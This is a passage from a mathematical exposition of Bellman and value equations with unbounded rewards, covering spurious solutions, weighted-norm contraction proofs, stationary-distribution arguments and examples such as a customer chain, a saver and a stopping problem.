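V(n) = 10n − 45 + B·0.83ⁿ + C·3.61ⁿ.

The equation at state 0 has not been used yet. It reduces to 0.325·V(0) = 0.225·V(1), which fixes B once we choose C. With C = 0 it gives B ≈ 48.825 and

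V(n) = 10n − 45 + 48.825·0.83ⁿ.

This function grows no faster than a straight line, so it satisfies the transversality condition and equals the discounted sum. It gives V(0) ≈ 3.825 and V(1) ≈ 5.525. V(0) is positive because a business with no customers may gain some later.

The term with 0.83ⁿ corrects the straight line for the floor at zero customers. 0.83ⁿ is the expected value of 0.9 raised to the time at which a business with n customers first reaches zero customers. The correction shrinks as n grows because a larger business is further from the floor. With 10 customers, it adds about 7.6 to the line's value of 55, for a total of 62.6.

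Any other choice of C gives a spurious solution. The equation at state 0 also has to hold for h, which leaves a single function and its multiples. If we scale it so that h(0) = 1, it is approximately

h(n) = 0.221·3.61ⁿ + 0.779·0.83ⁿ.

The first values of h are 1, 1.44 and 3.42, but by n = 10 it reaches about 84,000. In a chain without randomness, h has to grow by only 11% per step at this discount factor. Here the number of customers rises only a quarter of the time, so h must be much larger after a rise to make up for the frequent falls.

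As with the counter, every choice of V(0) gives a solution, so an error in V(0) goes unnoticed at first. The table compares the discounted sum with the solutions that start at 3.820 and 3.830.

| Customers | Discounted sum | Solution with V(0) = 3.820 | Solution with V(0) = 3.830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.825 | 3.820 | 3.830 |
| 1 | 5.525 | 5.518 | 5.532 |
| 2 | 8.636 | 8.619 | 8.653 |
| 5 | 24.2 | 23.6 | 24.9 |
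| 10 | 62.6 | −349.8 | 490.0 |

All three columns satisfy the value equation in every state. The negative value in the third column is wrong, since no customer ever pays a negative amount. The last column is positive for every n, so checking signs would not rule it out. However, because the rewards are non-negative, a finite, non-negative solution can never be smaller than the discounted sum. V* is therefore the smallest non-negative solution, and adding any positive multiple of h makes it larger.

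### Why simulation can miss the error

The remainder test depends on an expectation, and simulated paths can give a badly misleading estimate of it. In the customer chain, 0.9ᵗh(Xₜ) tends to zero along almost every path, but its expectation stays at h(n) for every t. The quantity converges with probability one because it is non-negative and its expected next value always equals its current value. The limit must be zero because the business keeps becoming empty, and at those times the quantity is only 0.9ᵗ.

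Extremely rare paths keep the expectation from shrinking to zero. Starting with 10 customers, it is about 84,000 at every date. After 100 steps, more than nine-tenths of it comes from paths on which the business has gained a customer at least 75 times, which happens with probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁵. A simulation with a billion paths would almost certainly include none of them, so the estimated remainder would be close to zero and the spurious solution would pass the test. The problem is immediately clear from the growth rate of 3.61, because the chain's expected discounted size is small enough to offset linear growth but not growth at that rate.

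Growth also identifies the right solution when there is no discounting. Queueing theorists then often subtract the long-run average reward g from each step's reward and solve

H(n) = n − g + E[H(n′)],

where n′ is the next number of customers and both g and H are unknown. This is a form of Poisson's equation. With the customer chain's probabilities and one unit per customer, the formula that Kanavetas and colleagues derive for linear costs becomes H(n) = n(n+1), and the average is g = 0.5. Any other number in place of g also allows a solution, but its H contains a term that grows like 3ⁿ. Bhulai and Spieksma (2003), in *On the uniqueness of solutions to the Poisson equations*, note that such equations have many solutions in general. They single out the one that stays within a constant multiple of a suitable weight function.

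## Proving uniqueness with a weight function

We can write down all the solutions for the customer chain and compare how fast they grow, but we can't do this for most models. A weight function lets us prove, without solving the equation, that exactly one solution stays within a given growth limit, and that this solution is the discounted sum.

### The conditions

A weight function w gives each state a positive number that limits how large rewards and values may be there. Let the reward r(s, a) and the distribution of the next state s′ depend on an action a as well as on the state. The standard conditions require numbers c and m such that, in every state and under every action,

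|r(s, a)| ≤ c·w(s) and E[w(s′)] ≤ m·w(s), with γm < 1.

Rewards can be unbounded as long as they never exceed a fixed multiple of the weight. The expected weight can also grow from one step to the next. The growth factor is the smallest number m such that the expected weight at the next step is always at most m times the current weight. The discount factor times m must be less than 1.

For the counter that pays 1.1ⁿ in state n, the weight w(n) = 1.1ⁿ gives c = 1 and m = 1.1, so γm = 0.99 when γ = 0.9. If the counter pays 1.12ⁿ, the weight w(n) = 1.12ⁿ gives γm = 1.008, which fails the requirement that γm < 1. No other weight can work, because the conditions imply a finite discounted sum and this counter's sum is infinite. A constant weight has m = 1 and covers only bounded rewards.

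### Why the operator contracts

Let ‖V‖ now stand for the weighted norm, the largest value of |V(s)|/w(s), so that |V(s)| ≤ ‖V‖·w(s) in every state. The operator with a choice of actions is

(TV)(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] }.

We first check that T keeps functions within the growth limit. For any action,

|r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]| ≤ c·w(s) + γ‖V‖·E[w(s′)] ≤ (c + γm‖V‖)·w(s).

The same bound holds for the maximum over actions, so if ‖V‖ is finite, ‖TV‖ is too.

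Now compare two candidates V and W under the same action. The rewards cancel, and the difference is at most

γE|V(s′) − W(s′)| ≤ γ‖V − W‖·E[w(s′)] ≤ γm‖V − W‖·w(s).

As in the bounded case, taking the maximum over actions cannot increase the difference, so dividing by w(s) gives

‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γm‖V − W‖.

So T is a contraction, with γm in place of γ. The functions with a finite weighted norm form a complete space, because dividing by w turns them into the bounded functions with their usual norm. Banach's fixed-point theorem then gives exactly one solution in this space. If there are no actions to choose from, the same proof works without the maximum.

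The solution satisfies ‖V‖ ≤ c + γm‖V‖, and therefore

|V(s)| ≤ c·w(s)/(1−γm).

For the counter with w(n) = gⁿ, the right-hand side equals the exact value, gⁿ/(1−γg), so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions.

The same conditions imply that the solution equals the expected discounted sum of rewards. Applying the growth condition t times gives E[w(Xₜ)] ≤ mᵗ·w(s), so the expected absolute discounted reward at date t is at most c·(γm)ᵗ·w(s). Since γm < 1, these bounds have a finite sum, and the absolute-value test succeeds. The remainder γⁿE[V(Xₙ)] is at most ‖V‖·(γm)ⁿ·w(s) in absolute value, which tends to zero, so the transversality condition also holds.

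When the model includes actions, these bounds hold under every policy. No policy can earn more than V(s), because V is at least r + γE[V(s′)] for each action and the remainder goes to zero. A policy that always picks a maximising action earns exactly V(s). With infinitely many actions, a maximum may not exist, so authors usually add continuity conditions to guarantee one.

The theorem guarantees uniqueness only among functions bounded by a multiple of w. The spurious solutions of the customer chain still exist, but they grow too fast to have a finite weighted norm.

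### Choosing a weight for the customer chain

The reward in the customer chain is n, so the weight must grow at least linearly. The weight w(n) = n + 1 fails because an empty business gains a customer with probability 0.25. This raises the expected weight from 1 to 1.25, and discounting by 0.9 lowers it only to 1.125, which is still more than 1. With one or more customers the expected weight falls, so w fails only in the empty state.

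Adding a larger constant solves this problem because it makes the same increase smaller relative to the weight. With w(n) = n + 10, the expected weight at the empty state rises from 10 to 10.25, so m = 1.025 and γm ≈ 0.92. More generally, if the expected weight never rises by more than b in one step, adding a constant k makes the growth factor at most 1 + b/k.

Exponential weights follow the same pattern. For n ≥ 1, the weight 3ⁿ has the expected next value

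0.25·3ⁿ⁺¹ + 0.75·3ⁿ⁻¹ = 3ⁿ,

so it does not grow at all on average. But at the empty state it rises from 1 to 0.25·3 + 0.75·1 = 1.5, and so m = 1.5. The weight 3ⁿ + 4 rises from 5 to 5.5 there, which gives m = 1.1 and γm = 0.99.

| Weight | Growth factor m | γm | Result for rewards of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | fails, because rewards exceed every multiple of 1 |
| n + 1 | 1.25 | 1.125 | fails at the empty state |
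| n + 10 | 1.025 | 0.92 | works |
| 3ⁿ | 1.5 | 1.35 | fails at the empty state |
| 3ⁿ + 4 | 1.1 | 0.99 | works |
| 3.3ⁿ + 10 | 1.052 | 0.95 | works |
| 4ⁿ + 10 | 1.19 | 1.07 | fails when there are many customers |

A constant cannot rescue 4ⁿ, because this weight grows by a factor of 0.25·4 + 0.75/4 ≈ 1.19 from every state with customers, and a constant is negligible when n is large. For a weight λⁿ plus a constant, the condition at large n is

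0.9·(0.25λ + 0.75/λ) < 1.

Setting the two sides equal gives the quadratic equation from the previous section, with roots of about 0.83 and 3.61. Any λ that is at least 1 and less than the larger root works if the constant is big enough. The spurious solutions grow like 3.61ⁿ, so no uniqueness proof could cover a larger range of growth rates on this chain. No admissible weight gives a spurious solution a finite norm, because the difference h between it and the true solution would then satisfy ‖h‖ ≤ γm‖h‖, which forces h = 0.

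A faster-growing weight lets us prove uniqueness among more functions but gives a looser bound on the value. For a business with n = 10 customers, whose true value is 62.6, the weight n + 10 gives a bound of about 258, while 3ⁿ + 4 gives one of more than 900,000. Both weights apply to the same solution, so we can use 3ⁿ + 4 to prove uniqueness and n + 10 to bound the value.

When the owner can choose between actions, fewer weight functions work, because the growth condition must hold under every action. Suppose the owner can advertise to raise the chance of gaining a customer from 0.25 to 0.6. The weight n + 10 still works, with γm ≈ 0.95. But the upper limit on the base of an exponential weight falls from 3.61 to about 1.36, even if advertising is so expensive that the owner would never choose it.

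### Building a weight from the rewards

If no simple formula suggests itself, the rewards can supply the weight. For a fixed policy, pick a number δ between γ and 1 and let

w(s) = 1 + E[|r(X₀)| + δ|r(X₁)| + δ²|r(X₂)| + …].

If the sum w(s) is finite in every state, it meets all the conditions. It is at least |r(s)|, so c = 1. Moving forward one step drops the first reward and divides the rest of the sum by δ, so E[w(s′)] ≤ w(s)/δ, and therefore γm ≤ γ/δ < 1.

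QuantEcon's *Recursive Decision Processes* adapts this construction to a saver who chooses how much to consume and whose utility is non-negative and increases with consumption. The weight at each level of wealth is the expected sum of utilities, discounted at δ, that the saver would get if they could consume all their wealth at each date and still have it evolve as if they had spent nothing. This plan is impossible, but no feasible plan can give more wealth or utility at any date, so the same weight works for every policy. QuantEcon notes that weighted contractions work best for maximisation problems whose rewards are unbounded above but bounded below. This leaves out log utility, which is unbounded below near zero consumption.

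The construction also shows that the weight method requires more than a finite discounted sum at γ. A suitable weight for a fixed policy exists exactly when the absolute-value test still succeeds, from every state, at some discount factor above γ. If a weight exists, expected rewards grow by a factor of at most m per step, so the test succeeds with any discount factor below 1/m, which is greater than γ.

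Some discounted sums converge even though no weight with γm < 1 works. Take a counter whose reward in state n is 0.9⁻ⁿ/(n+1)², again with γ = 0.9. Starting from 0, its discounted rewards are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. With such a weight, the discounted rewards would have to shrink at least as fast as (γm)ⁿ, up to a constant factor, but 1/(n+1)² shrinks more slowly than that.

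van Nunen (1976), in *Contracting Markov Decision Processes*, gives a more elaborate example with the same difficulty. Its rewards have both signs and its absolute sum converges, but no weight is large enough for the rewards while growing slowly enough. He could still handle it by combining weights with an idea of Harrison's.

### How the method developed

Harrison's limit on the expected change in reward amounts, in van Nunen's terms, to shifting the space of functions. For a fixed policy, write V(s) = r(s)/(1−γ) + U(s), where the first term is what the current reward would be worth if it never changed. Substituting this into the value equation gives

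U(s) = γ(E[r(s′)] − r(s))/(1−γ) + γE[U(s′)].

This is a value equation for U, and its reward is bounded whenever the expected change in r is bounded. On the customer chain, the new reward is −4.5 when there are customers and 2.25 when there are none, so U lies between −45 and 22.5, and V(n) lies between 10n − 45 and 10n + 22.5. These limits are much tighter than those from the weights above. If the original reward were n² instead, its expected change would be 1 − n for n ≥ 1, which is unbounded, so Harrison's condition would fail, but the weight n² + 10 would still work.

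Lippman introduced weighted norms to the field in his work on semi-Markov decision processes, where the time between decisions can be random, starting with a paper in 1973. His 1975 paper, *On Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, replaced the polynomial bound on rewards with a limit on a weighted moment of the next state. The proof used an approach Denardo had introduced in 1967, showing that T contracts over several steps even if it may not contract over one.

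For example, with the weight n + 1 on the customer chain, the expected weight four steps after starting from an empty business is only about 1.40, because the business often loses the customers it has gained. Four steps of discounting multiply this by 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, which gives 0.92. One, two or three steps of T may increase the weighted distance between two functions, but four steps always reduce it. The solution of TV = V is therefore unique, because any solution is also a fixed point of T applied four times, and that operator has only one fixed point.

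*Markov programming by successive approximations with respect to weighted supremum norms* (Wessels, 1977) studied these norms more generally. *A Note on Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards* (van Nunen and Wessels, 1978) then showed that, under Lippman's conditions, adding a large enough constant inside the weight makes T contract in one step instead of several, by a factor as close to γ as one likes. The paper's example is a queue whose server can be switched off. While the server is off, the next event is always an arrival, so the weight n + k grows by the largest proportion when the queue is empty. To get γm down to 0.95 with γ = 0.9, k must be at least 18.

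Changing the norm works more generally. If d is the original distance and T contracts over several steps, van Nunen and Wessels measure the distance between V and W by the largest of

d(V, W), d(TV, TW)/a, d(T²V, T²W)/a², …

for some a < 1 that keeps these numbers bounded. Applying T moves every term one place along the list, so the new distance shrinks by at least the factor a. They credit a version of this idea to Fox.

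They also point out that discounting is not essential, because the proof uses only the product γm. Suppose the business in the customer chain closes for good when it loses its last customer. Let the weight and V both be zero in the closed state, and let w(n) = 3ⁿᐟ² for n ≥ 1. Then m ≈ 0.87, so the equation has a unique solution within this growth limit even with γ = 1. That solution is V(n) = n² + 2n, the total expected payment.

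Weighted contractions reached economics later. Boyd (1990), in *Recursive Utility and the Ramsey Problem*, used them for preferences in which today's utility can be a nonlinear function of current consumption and future utility. He replaced the multi-step argument with one based on monotonicity. He assumed that raising V never lowers TV, that T applied to zero stays within a multiple of w, and that adding A·w to V, for any A > 0, raises TV by at most θA·w, with θ < 1. Any two candidates V and W satisfy V ≤ W + ‖V − W‖·w, so TV ≤ TW + θ‖V − W‖·w. Swapping V and W bounds the difference in the other direction, so T is a contraction.

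For ordinary discounted utility that grows like consumption to the power η, Boyd's condition is γgᵑ < 1, where g is the largest factor by which consumption can grow per period in the long run. With γ = 0.9 and square-root utility, consumption can grow by up to about 23% per period. When the condition fails, the sum of discounted utilities can diverge. For example, if γgᵑ = 1, consumption that grows by a factor of g each period adds the same discounted utility at every date. Non-negative utility that grows no faster than log(1 + x), where x is consumption, satisfies the condition for every g once a constant is added to the weight function.

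Finding a weight can still take ingenuity. Rincón-Zapatero and Rodríguez-Palmero, who also study unbounded problems in economics, accept that Boyd's approach can be useful in specific problems but find it difficult to apply.

### The same conditions in a 2026 game

Researchers still use these conditions in much the same form. *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (Feng and Guo, 2026) studies two players with opposed interests who can each influence a process and end it. In its example, a client sends tasks to a service provider. The client can submit tasks more often, the provider can add processing capacity, and either can terminate the agreement. The provider owes compensation for every unfinished task, and the number of unfinished tasks, x, has no upper limit.

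The weight function is 10 + x, where x is the number of tasks. Since x rises with probability at most 0.38, the expected weight grows by the largest factor when there are no tasks, from 10 to 10.38, so m = 1.038. The discount factor depends on x but never exceeds 0.92, and 0.92 × 1.038 ≈ 0.955, which is below 1. Any constant above about 4.4 would also have worked in place of 10.

In the game's equation, one player maximises over actions while the other minimises, both may randomise, and the payments for ending the agreement limit the result from above and below. None of these operations can increase the difference between two candidate functions, so the contraction proof still works. Feng and Guo show that the equation has one solution bounded by a multiple of the weight, and that this solution is the value of the game. In their numerical example, the client ends the agreement when at most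 two or at least seven tasks are unfinished, and the provider ends it when at least six are.

### Averaging over the stationary distribution

If the policy is fixed, we can also prove uniqueness without a weight function, by using a stationary distribution π of the Markov chain. Stationary means that if we draw s from π, then the next state s′ also has distribution π. For the customer chain, π(n) = (2/3)·(1/3)ⁿ.

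We measure the distance between V and W by the average of |V(s) − W(s)| when s has distribution π. We call a function integrable if its average absolute value under π is finite, and we assume that r is integrable. As before, TV − TW equals γE[V(s′) − W(s′)]. Its average absolute value is at most γ times the average of |V(s′) − W(s′)|, which equals the distance between V and W because s′ has the same distribution as s.

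So T contracts by γ, with no growth factor. The integrable functions form a complete space under this distance, so the equation has exactly one integrable solution. The average of A(s), the expected discounted sum of absolute rewards, is the average of |r| divided by 1 − γ. The expected discounted sum of rewards is therefore also integrable, so it is that solution.

The average reward under π on the customer chain is 0.5, so the average value is 0.5/(1−0.9) = 5. The spurious solutions grow like 3.61ⁿ while the probabilities shrink like 3⁻ⁿ, so their average size is infinite and the theorem excludes them.

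This argument can avoid the need to find a weight function or check how quickly V may grow. For the firm that earns exp(x), suppose x′ = ρx + noise, where |ρ| < 1 and the noise is normally distributed. The stationary distribution of x is also normal, so exp(x) has a finite mean and the equation has exactly one integrable solution.

The argument identifies V only in states that have positive probability under π (or, when x is continuous, outside a set of probability zero). If the chain can start in states that it eventually leaves forever, two solutions may differ in those states even if they agree everywhere else. Every state of the customer chain has positive probability, so the argument identifies V in all of them.

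The argument also fails for some rewards that a weight can handle. Let the customer chain pay 3.3ⁿ instead of n. The average reward under π is then

(2/3)·(1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + …) = ∞,

so r is not integrable. The weight 3.3ⁿ + 10 nevertheless gives γm ≈ 0.95, and the value of an empty business is finite, at about 83.1. The expected reward at date t does grow without limit as t increases, which is why its long-run average is infinite. But it grows by at most about 5% per step in the long run, and discounting at 0.9 can offset growth of up to 11%.

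When the policy can change, the stationary distribution no longer controls the transitions. Each policy may have its own stationary distribution, or none. For example, if the owner of the business always advertises, the number of customers tends to grow forever and the chain has no stationary distribution.

Even with two states, the contraction can fail. Suppose the current policy leads to state 2 with probability 0.01 from either state, so π also gives state 2 probability 0.01. If V and W agree in state 1 and differ by 1 in state 2, their average distance is 0.01. Now suppose another action moves from state 1 to state 2 for certain and is the best choice in state 1 under both functions. After one application of T, the functions differ in state 1 by the discount factor, 0.9. State 1 has probability 0.99, so their average distance is now at least 0.89. The weighted norm avoids this failure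 because its growth condition covers every action, including those that lead to states the current policy rarely visits.

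## Choosing actions when the equation has several solutions

When someone chooses the actions, each policy has its own discounted sum. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest discounted sum that any policy earns from s. If policies can get arbitrarily close to some number without reaching it, V*(s) is that number. The Bellman optimality equation is the value equation with a maximum over actions:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] }.

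(If there is no largest value on the right, the maximum becomes a supremum.) Under the weight-function conditions, V* is the only solution within the growth limit. Kamihigashi stresses that without those conditions, whether V* satisfies the equation and whether every solution must be V* are separate questions. V* almost always satisfies the equation, but other functions can easily satisfy it too.

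### When the optimal value satisfies the equation

A plan consists of a first action and everything that comes after it. Its total is the first reward plus γ times the total from the next state s′ onwards. To find the best plan, we can therefore take the best continuation for each first action, which is worth V*(s′), and then pick the first action with the highest total. This gives the optimality equation with V* on both sides.

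For problems without randomness, Kamihigashi (2007) proved in *On the Principle of Optimality for Nonstationary Deterministic Dynamic Programming* that the argument fails only when the right-hand side contains −∞ + ∞. The result holds for any set of states and doesn't require discounting. His counterexample is a single choice between two options, without discounting. One gives a reward of 0 in every period, and the other gives −∞ immediately and then 1 in every later period. The running total of the second option is always −∞, so V* is 0 at the start. But the rewards after the first period add up to +∞, so the right-hand side is undefined for that option. Discounting doesn't prevent this, because later rewards of 1.12ⁿ also have an infinite total at γ = 0.9.

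Dropping every action whose immediate reward is −∞ always fixes the equation. The equation needs no fix if every reward is finite, or if V* is below +∞ in every state.

With random transitions, a continuation has to specify a plan for each possible next state. If there are uncountably many such states, the function formed by these separate choices may be too irregular to have an expectation. Bloise, Le Van and Vailakis (2024), in *Do Not Blame Bellman*, call this a major obstacle in stochastic problems, and authors usually add technical conditions to avoid it.

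### A saver who can always wait

Bloise and colleagues found surprisingly few published examples in which the optimality equation has several solutions, so they constructed one. It extends their saver whose unspent wealth grows by a factor of 1/γ per period. This time she chooses how much to spend. From wealth x she consumes an amount z between 0 and x, which gives her a utility of √(z+1) − 1, and she starts the next period with (x−z)/γ. The optimality equation is

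V(x) = max over 0 ≤ z ≤ x of { √(z+1) − 1 + γV((x−z)/γ) }.

We can find V* without using this equation. Since wealth grows at exactly the rate at which she discounts, consuming one unit t periods from now uses up γᵗ units of today's wealth. The only limit on her consumption z₀, z₁, z₂, … is therefore

z₀ + γz₁ + γ²z₂ + … ≤ x.

Each extra unit consumed within a period adds less utility than the one before, so she does best to consume the same amount in every period. The most she can afford is (1−γ)x, which keeps her wealth at x forever. Adding up the discounted utilities gives

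V*(x) = (√((1−γ)x + 1) − 1)/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.9 and x = 10, she consumes 1 and gets √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 per period, for a discounted total of 4.14.

This function satisfies the optimality equation. With V* on the right-hand side, the derivative with respect to z is

1/(2√(z+1)) − 1/(2√((1−γ)(x−z)/γ + 1)),

which is zero when z = (1−γ)x. The expression in braces is concave in z, so this is its maximum, and its value there is V*(x).

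Now try a straight line, V(x) = kx. The discount factor cancels the growth of wealth, and the right-hand side becomes

max over 0 ≤ z ≤ x of { √(z+1) − 1 + k(x−z) }.

Increasing consumption z adds utility at a rate of 1/(2√(z+1)), which is never more than 1/2, and reduces future value at a rate of k. If k is at least 1/2, the best choice is z = 0, and the right-hand side equals kx. So every line with slope at least 1/2 solves the equation. At x = 10, the line with slope 1/2 gives 5, the line with slope 1 gives 10, and steeper lines give values as large as we like.

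Flatter lines do not solve the equation. With k = 0.4, for example, consuming 0.5625 adds 0.25 in utility and gives up only 0.225 in future value, so the right-hand side exceeds 0.4x for anyone who has at least that much to consume.

Someone who solved the equation numerically and found one of the steeper lines would conclude that the saver should never consume, but never consuming earns 0. After 50 periods without consuming, she has about 1,940. The line with slope 1/2 assigns that wealth a value of 970, which is still 5 when discounted back to the start.

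Under this policy the remainder γⁿV(xₙ) stays at 5 for every n, so the transversality condition fails. Under the plan of consuming 1 per period, wealth stays at 10 and the remainder for the same V is 5·0.9ⁿ, which tends to zero. Testing the remainder along the truly optimal path would therefore miss the error.

### Excluding the lines by their growth

The largest reward she can get in one period is √(x+1) − 1, which is at most √x. And whatever she consumes,

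γ·√((x−z)/γ) ≤ √γ·√x.

So √x works as a weight, with γm = √γ ≈ 0.95, and by the weighted contraction theorem the equation has only one solution bounded by a multiple of √x. (The weight is zero at x = 0, but every solution is zero there too.) The true value satisfies this bound, since V*(x) ≤ √(x/(1−γ)) ≈ 3.16·√x.

No line kx with a positive slope k stays below λ√x at every level of wealth x, whatever the constant λ, because kx exceeds λ√x once x exceeds (λ/k)². The bound may exclude a line only at high levels of wealth, though. With λ = 3.16 and k = 1/2, the line stays below the bound until x reaches about 40. At x = 10, the bound is about 10, so it doesn't rule out the incorrect value of 5.

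### Where the extra solutions come from

Each of these lines is the correct optimal value for a different saver, who also gets k for every unit of discounted wealth she never spends. Consuming a unit gives her at most 1/2 and leaving it unspent gives her k, so when k ≥ 1/2 it is optimal for her to spend nothing and get kx. Bloise and colleagues prove more generally that if some policy attains the maximum in a solution's equation, that solution is the optimal value for some utility that satisfies each policy's value equation. The discounted sum is one such utility, and the others add a bubble to it.

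*Do Not Blame Bellman* shows that, under continuity conditions and for functions between suitable upper and lower bounds, maximising over actions does not create multiple solutions by itself. If the optimality equation has several solutions within those bounds, so does the value equation of some fixed policy.

The main step compares two solutions, V and W. Let g be a policy that attains the maximum in the equation for V, and let G be the operator that always uses g's action, so GV = V. The policy g may not be the best one when W gives the future values, so GW ≤ W. Applying G repeatedly to W therefore gives a decreasing sequence, whose limit U solves g's value equation and satisfies U ≤ W. If that equation has only one solution, then U = V, so V ≤ W. Exchanging V and W gives the opposite inequality, so the two are equal.

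In the saver example, let V(x) = x/2, so that g is the policy of never consuming, and let W = V*. Applying G to V* n times gives γⁿV*(x/γⁿ), which tends to zero because V* grows only like a square root. The limit, U = 0, is the true value of never consuming. U differs from x/2, although both solve the policy's value equation, as does every line through the origin.

Not every bubble survives the maximisation. The line 0.4x fails the optimality equation because it leaves the saver a reason to consume.

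### A solution that is too low

Spurious solutions can also be lower than the optimal value. An example comes from *Existence and Uniqueness of Solutions to the Bellman Equation* (Rincón-Zapatero and Rodríguez-Palmero, 2003). Someone with stock x chooses the next stock y, between 0 and 2x, and receives −2x + y. This reward is never positive, and it is 0 if the stock doubles. Doubling forever is therefore optimal, and V*(x) = 0.

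With γ = 1/2, the candidate V(x) = ax turns the right-hand side of the optimality equation into

−2x + max over 0 ≤ y ≤ 2x of { (1 + a/2)·y }.

If a ≥ −2, the coefficient of y is not negative, so y = 2x attains the maximum and the expression equals ax. Every a ≥ −2 therefore gives a solution. For a starting stock of 10, the values given by these solutions include every number from −20 upward, although no policy can earn more than 0.

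If x is positive, doubling the stock is the best action under all of these solutions, except at a = −2, where every y is equally good. So these solutions lead to the optimal policy even when they give the wrong value, whereas the saver's lines gave both a wrong value and a bad policy.

Raising the discount factor to 0.9 makes the example more troublesome. Only two of the lines still solve the equation, V(x) = 0 and V(x) = −2x. Under the second, carrying a unit of stock into the next period brings in 1 now and costs 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 later, so the best choice is y = 0. The owner then pays 2x once and nothing afterwards, so this policy earns exactly −2x.

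So the policy is the best one according to V, and it earns exactly the amount given by V, but doubling the stock would earn more. Comparing the policy's earnings with V would not reveal the mistake, but checking how V grows would. If the stock doubles at every step, the remainder is 0.9ⁿ·(−2)·2ⁿx, which falls without limit. Rincón-Zapatero and Rodríguez-Palmero call this case "rather pathological", and their method of solving a sequence of truncated problems also gives −2x when γ > 1/2. Under conditions that exclude the case, they prove that V* is the smallest continuous solution, and the only one whose discounted value has no positive limit along any path.

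### A correct value that no policy attains

Even the right solution can recommend a bad policy. When rewards are bounded and each state has finitely many actions, some policy always attains V*. Hordijk and Tijms (1971), in *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming*, showed that this can fail with unbounded rewards. In a slightly rescaled version of their problem, a decision-maker can stop or wait at each step. Waiting pays nothing. Stopping after n steps pays

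(n/(n+1))·γ⁻ⁿ

and ends the process. The factor γ⁻ⁿ exactly offsets the discounting, so stopping after n steps is worth n/(n+1) at the start. Stopping after 9 steps is worth 0.9, and stopping after 99 steps is worth 0.99. The optimal value at the start is 1, but no stopping time reaches it, and waiting forever earns 0.

Randomising doesn't help either. The expected reward from a random stopping time is an average of numbers below 1, so it is also below 1. Hordijk and Tijms prove that no rule is optimal, even among rules that can randomise and depend on the whole history.

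After n steps without stopping, the optimal value is V*(n) = γ⁻ⁿ. It satisfies the optimality equation:

max{ (n/(n+1))·γ⁻ⁿ, γ·γ⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ } = γ⁻ⁿ.

In every state, waiting is the only action that attains the maximum. A decision-maker who takes the better action at every step therefore waits forever and earns nothing. The equation also has spurious solutions, because αγ⁻ⁿ satisfies it for every α ≥ 1, and waiting is the better action under all of them.

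The distinction between thrifty and equalizing policies, which goes back to Dubins and Savage, explains this failure. The lecture notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) present it for discounted problems with non-negative rewards. A policy is thrifty if it always chooses actions that attain the maximum in the equation for V*. It is equalizing if γⁿE[V*(Xₙ)] tends to zero under that policy. A policy is optimal exactly when it is thrifty and equalizing.

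To see why, call the gap between the maximum and what the chosen action gives the loss at that step. Substituting the equation into itself shows that

V*(s) = the policy's discounted sum + its expected discounted losses + the limit of γⁿE[V*(Xₙ)].

If V* is finite and the rewards are non-negative, the last two terms can't be negative, so the policy earns V* only when both are zero. Waiting forever has no losses, but the limit is 1. Stopping after n steps makes the limit zero and causes a loss of 1/(n+1). By contrast, the saver who never consumes has a remainder that tends to zero when measured with V*, but she loses a little each period. Starting from 10, she loses only about 0.065 in the first period, but her discounted losses over all periods add up to the full 4.14.

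The optimal value can be infinite even though every fixed stopping time earns a finite amount. Suppose stopping after n steps pays 2ⁿγ⁻ⁿ, which has a discounted value of 2ⁿ at the start. Waiting one more step doubles that value, so the supremum is infinite. The equation then has no finite solution, because a solution would have to satisfy V(n) ≥ γV(n+1) and V(n) ≥ 2ⁿγ⁻ⁿ in every state n, so V(0) would have to be at least 2ⁿ for every n. Each fixed stopping time passes the absolute-value test, so testing them one at a time would not reveal that the optimal value is infinite.

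Here a random rule does attain the infinite optimum. If the decision-maker waits one step and then flips a fair coin at every step to decide whether to stop, the chance of stopping after n steps is 2⁻ⁿ. The expected discounted payment is then 1 + 1 + 1 + …, as in the St Petersburg game. Hordijk and Tijms point out that Derman's earlier counterexample, published in 1965, has this feature. Derman's example showed that an optimal policy may have to randomise, while theirs shows that there may be no optimal policy of any kind.

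### Verifying a candidate and its policy

Suppose we have a finite solution V of the optimality equation and a policy g that attains the maximum in every state. Assume also that every policy has a well-defined discounted sum below +∞. Substituting the equation into itself n times shows that, under any policy,

V(s) ≥ E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁] + γⁿE[V(Xₙ)],

where rₜ is the reward at step t. Under g the two sides are equal. To verify the candidate, we check its growth and then the earnings of its policy.

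For the growth check, we show that the limit of γⁿE[V(Xₙ)] is non-negative under every policy whose discounted sum is above −∞. The inequality then implies that V(s) is at least as large as each such policy's discounted sum, so V ≥ V*. Any non-negative V passes this check, as does any V bounded by a multiple of a weight that satisfies the conditions of the contraction theorem.

Then we calculate the value of g directly from its rewards and compare it with V in every state. If the two agree, V can't exceed V*, since V* is at least the value of g. Together with the growth check, this proves that V = V* and that g is optimal.

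Both checks are necessary. The saver's line x/2 passes the growth check because it is never negative, but it fails the comparison with its policy, which earns 0 rather than 5. The solution −2x in the stock example passes the comparison with its policy but fails the growth check.

V may still be correct even if g earns less than V. In the stopping problem, the correct value γ⁻ⁿ passes the growth check, but its policy earns 0. We can still verify this value by finding other policies that earn amounts arbitrarily close to it, such as stopping after a large number of steps. For problems without randomness, Kamihigashi gives a condition that doesn't involve a policy. If the limit of γⁿV(xₙ) is at most zero along every feasible path, then V ≤ V*. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The correct value in the stopping problem fails it, because γⁿ·γ⁻ⁿ = 1 on the path that always waits.

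The customer chain shows how little work the procedure can take. Suppose the advertising that raises the chance of gaining a customer from 0.25 to 0.6 costs 7 per step. A natural candidate is the chain's value without advertising,

V(n) = 10n − 45 + 48.825·0.83ⁿ.

To see whether it solves the optimality equation, compare the cost of one step of advertising with the gain. With n ≥ 1 customers, the gain is

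0.9·0.35·(V(n+1) − V(n−1)).

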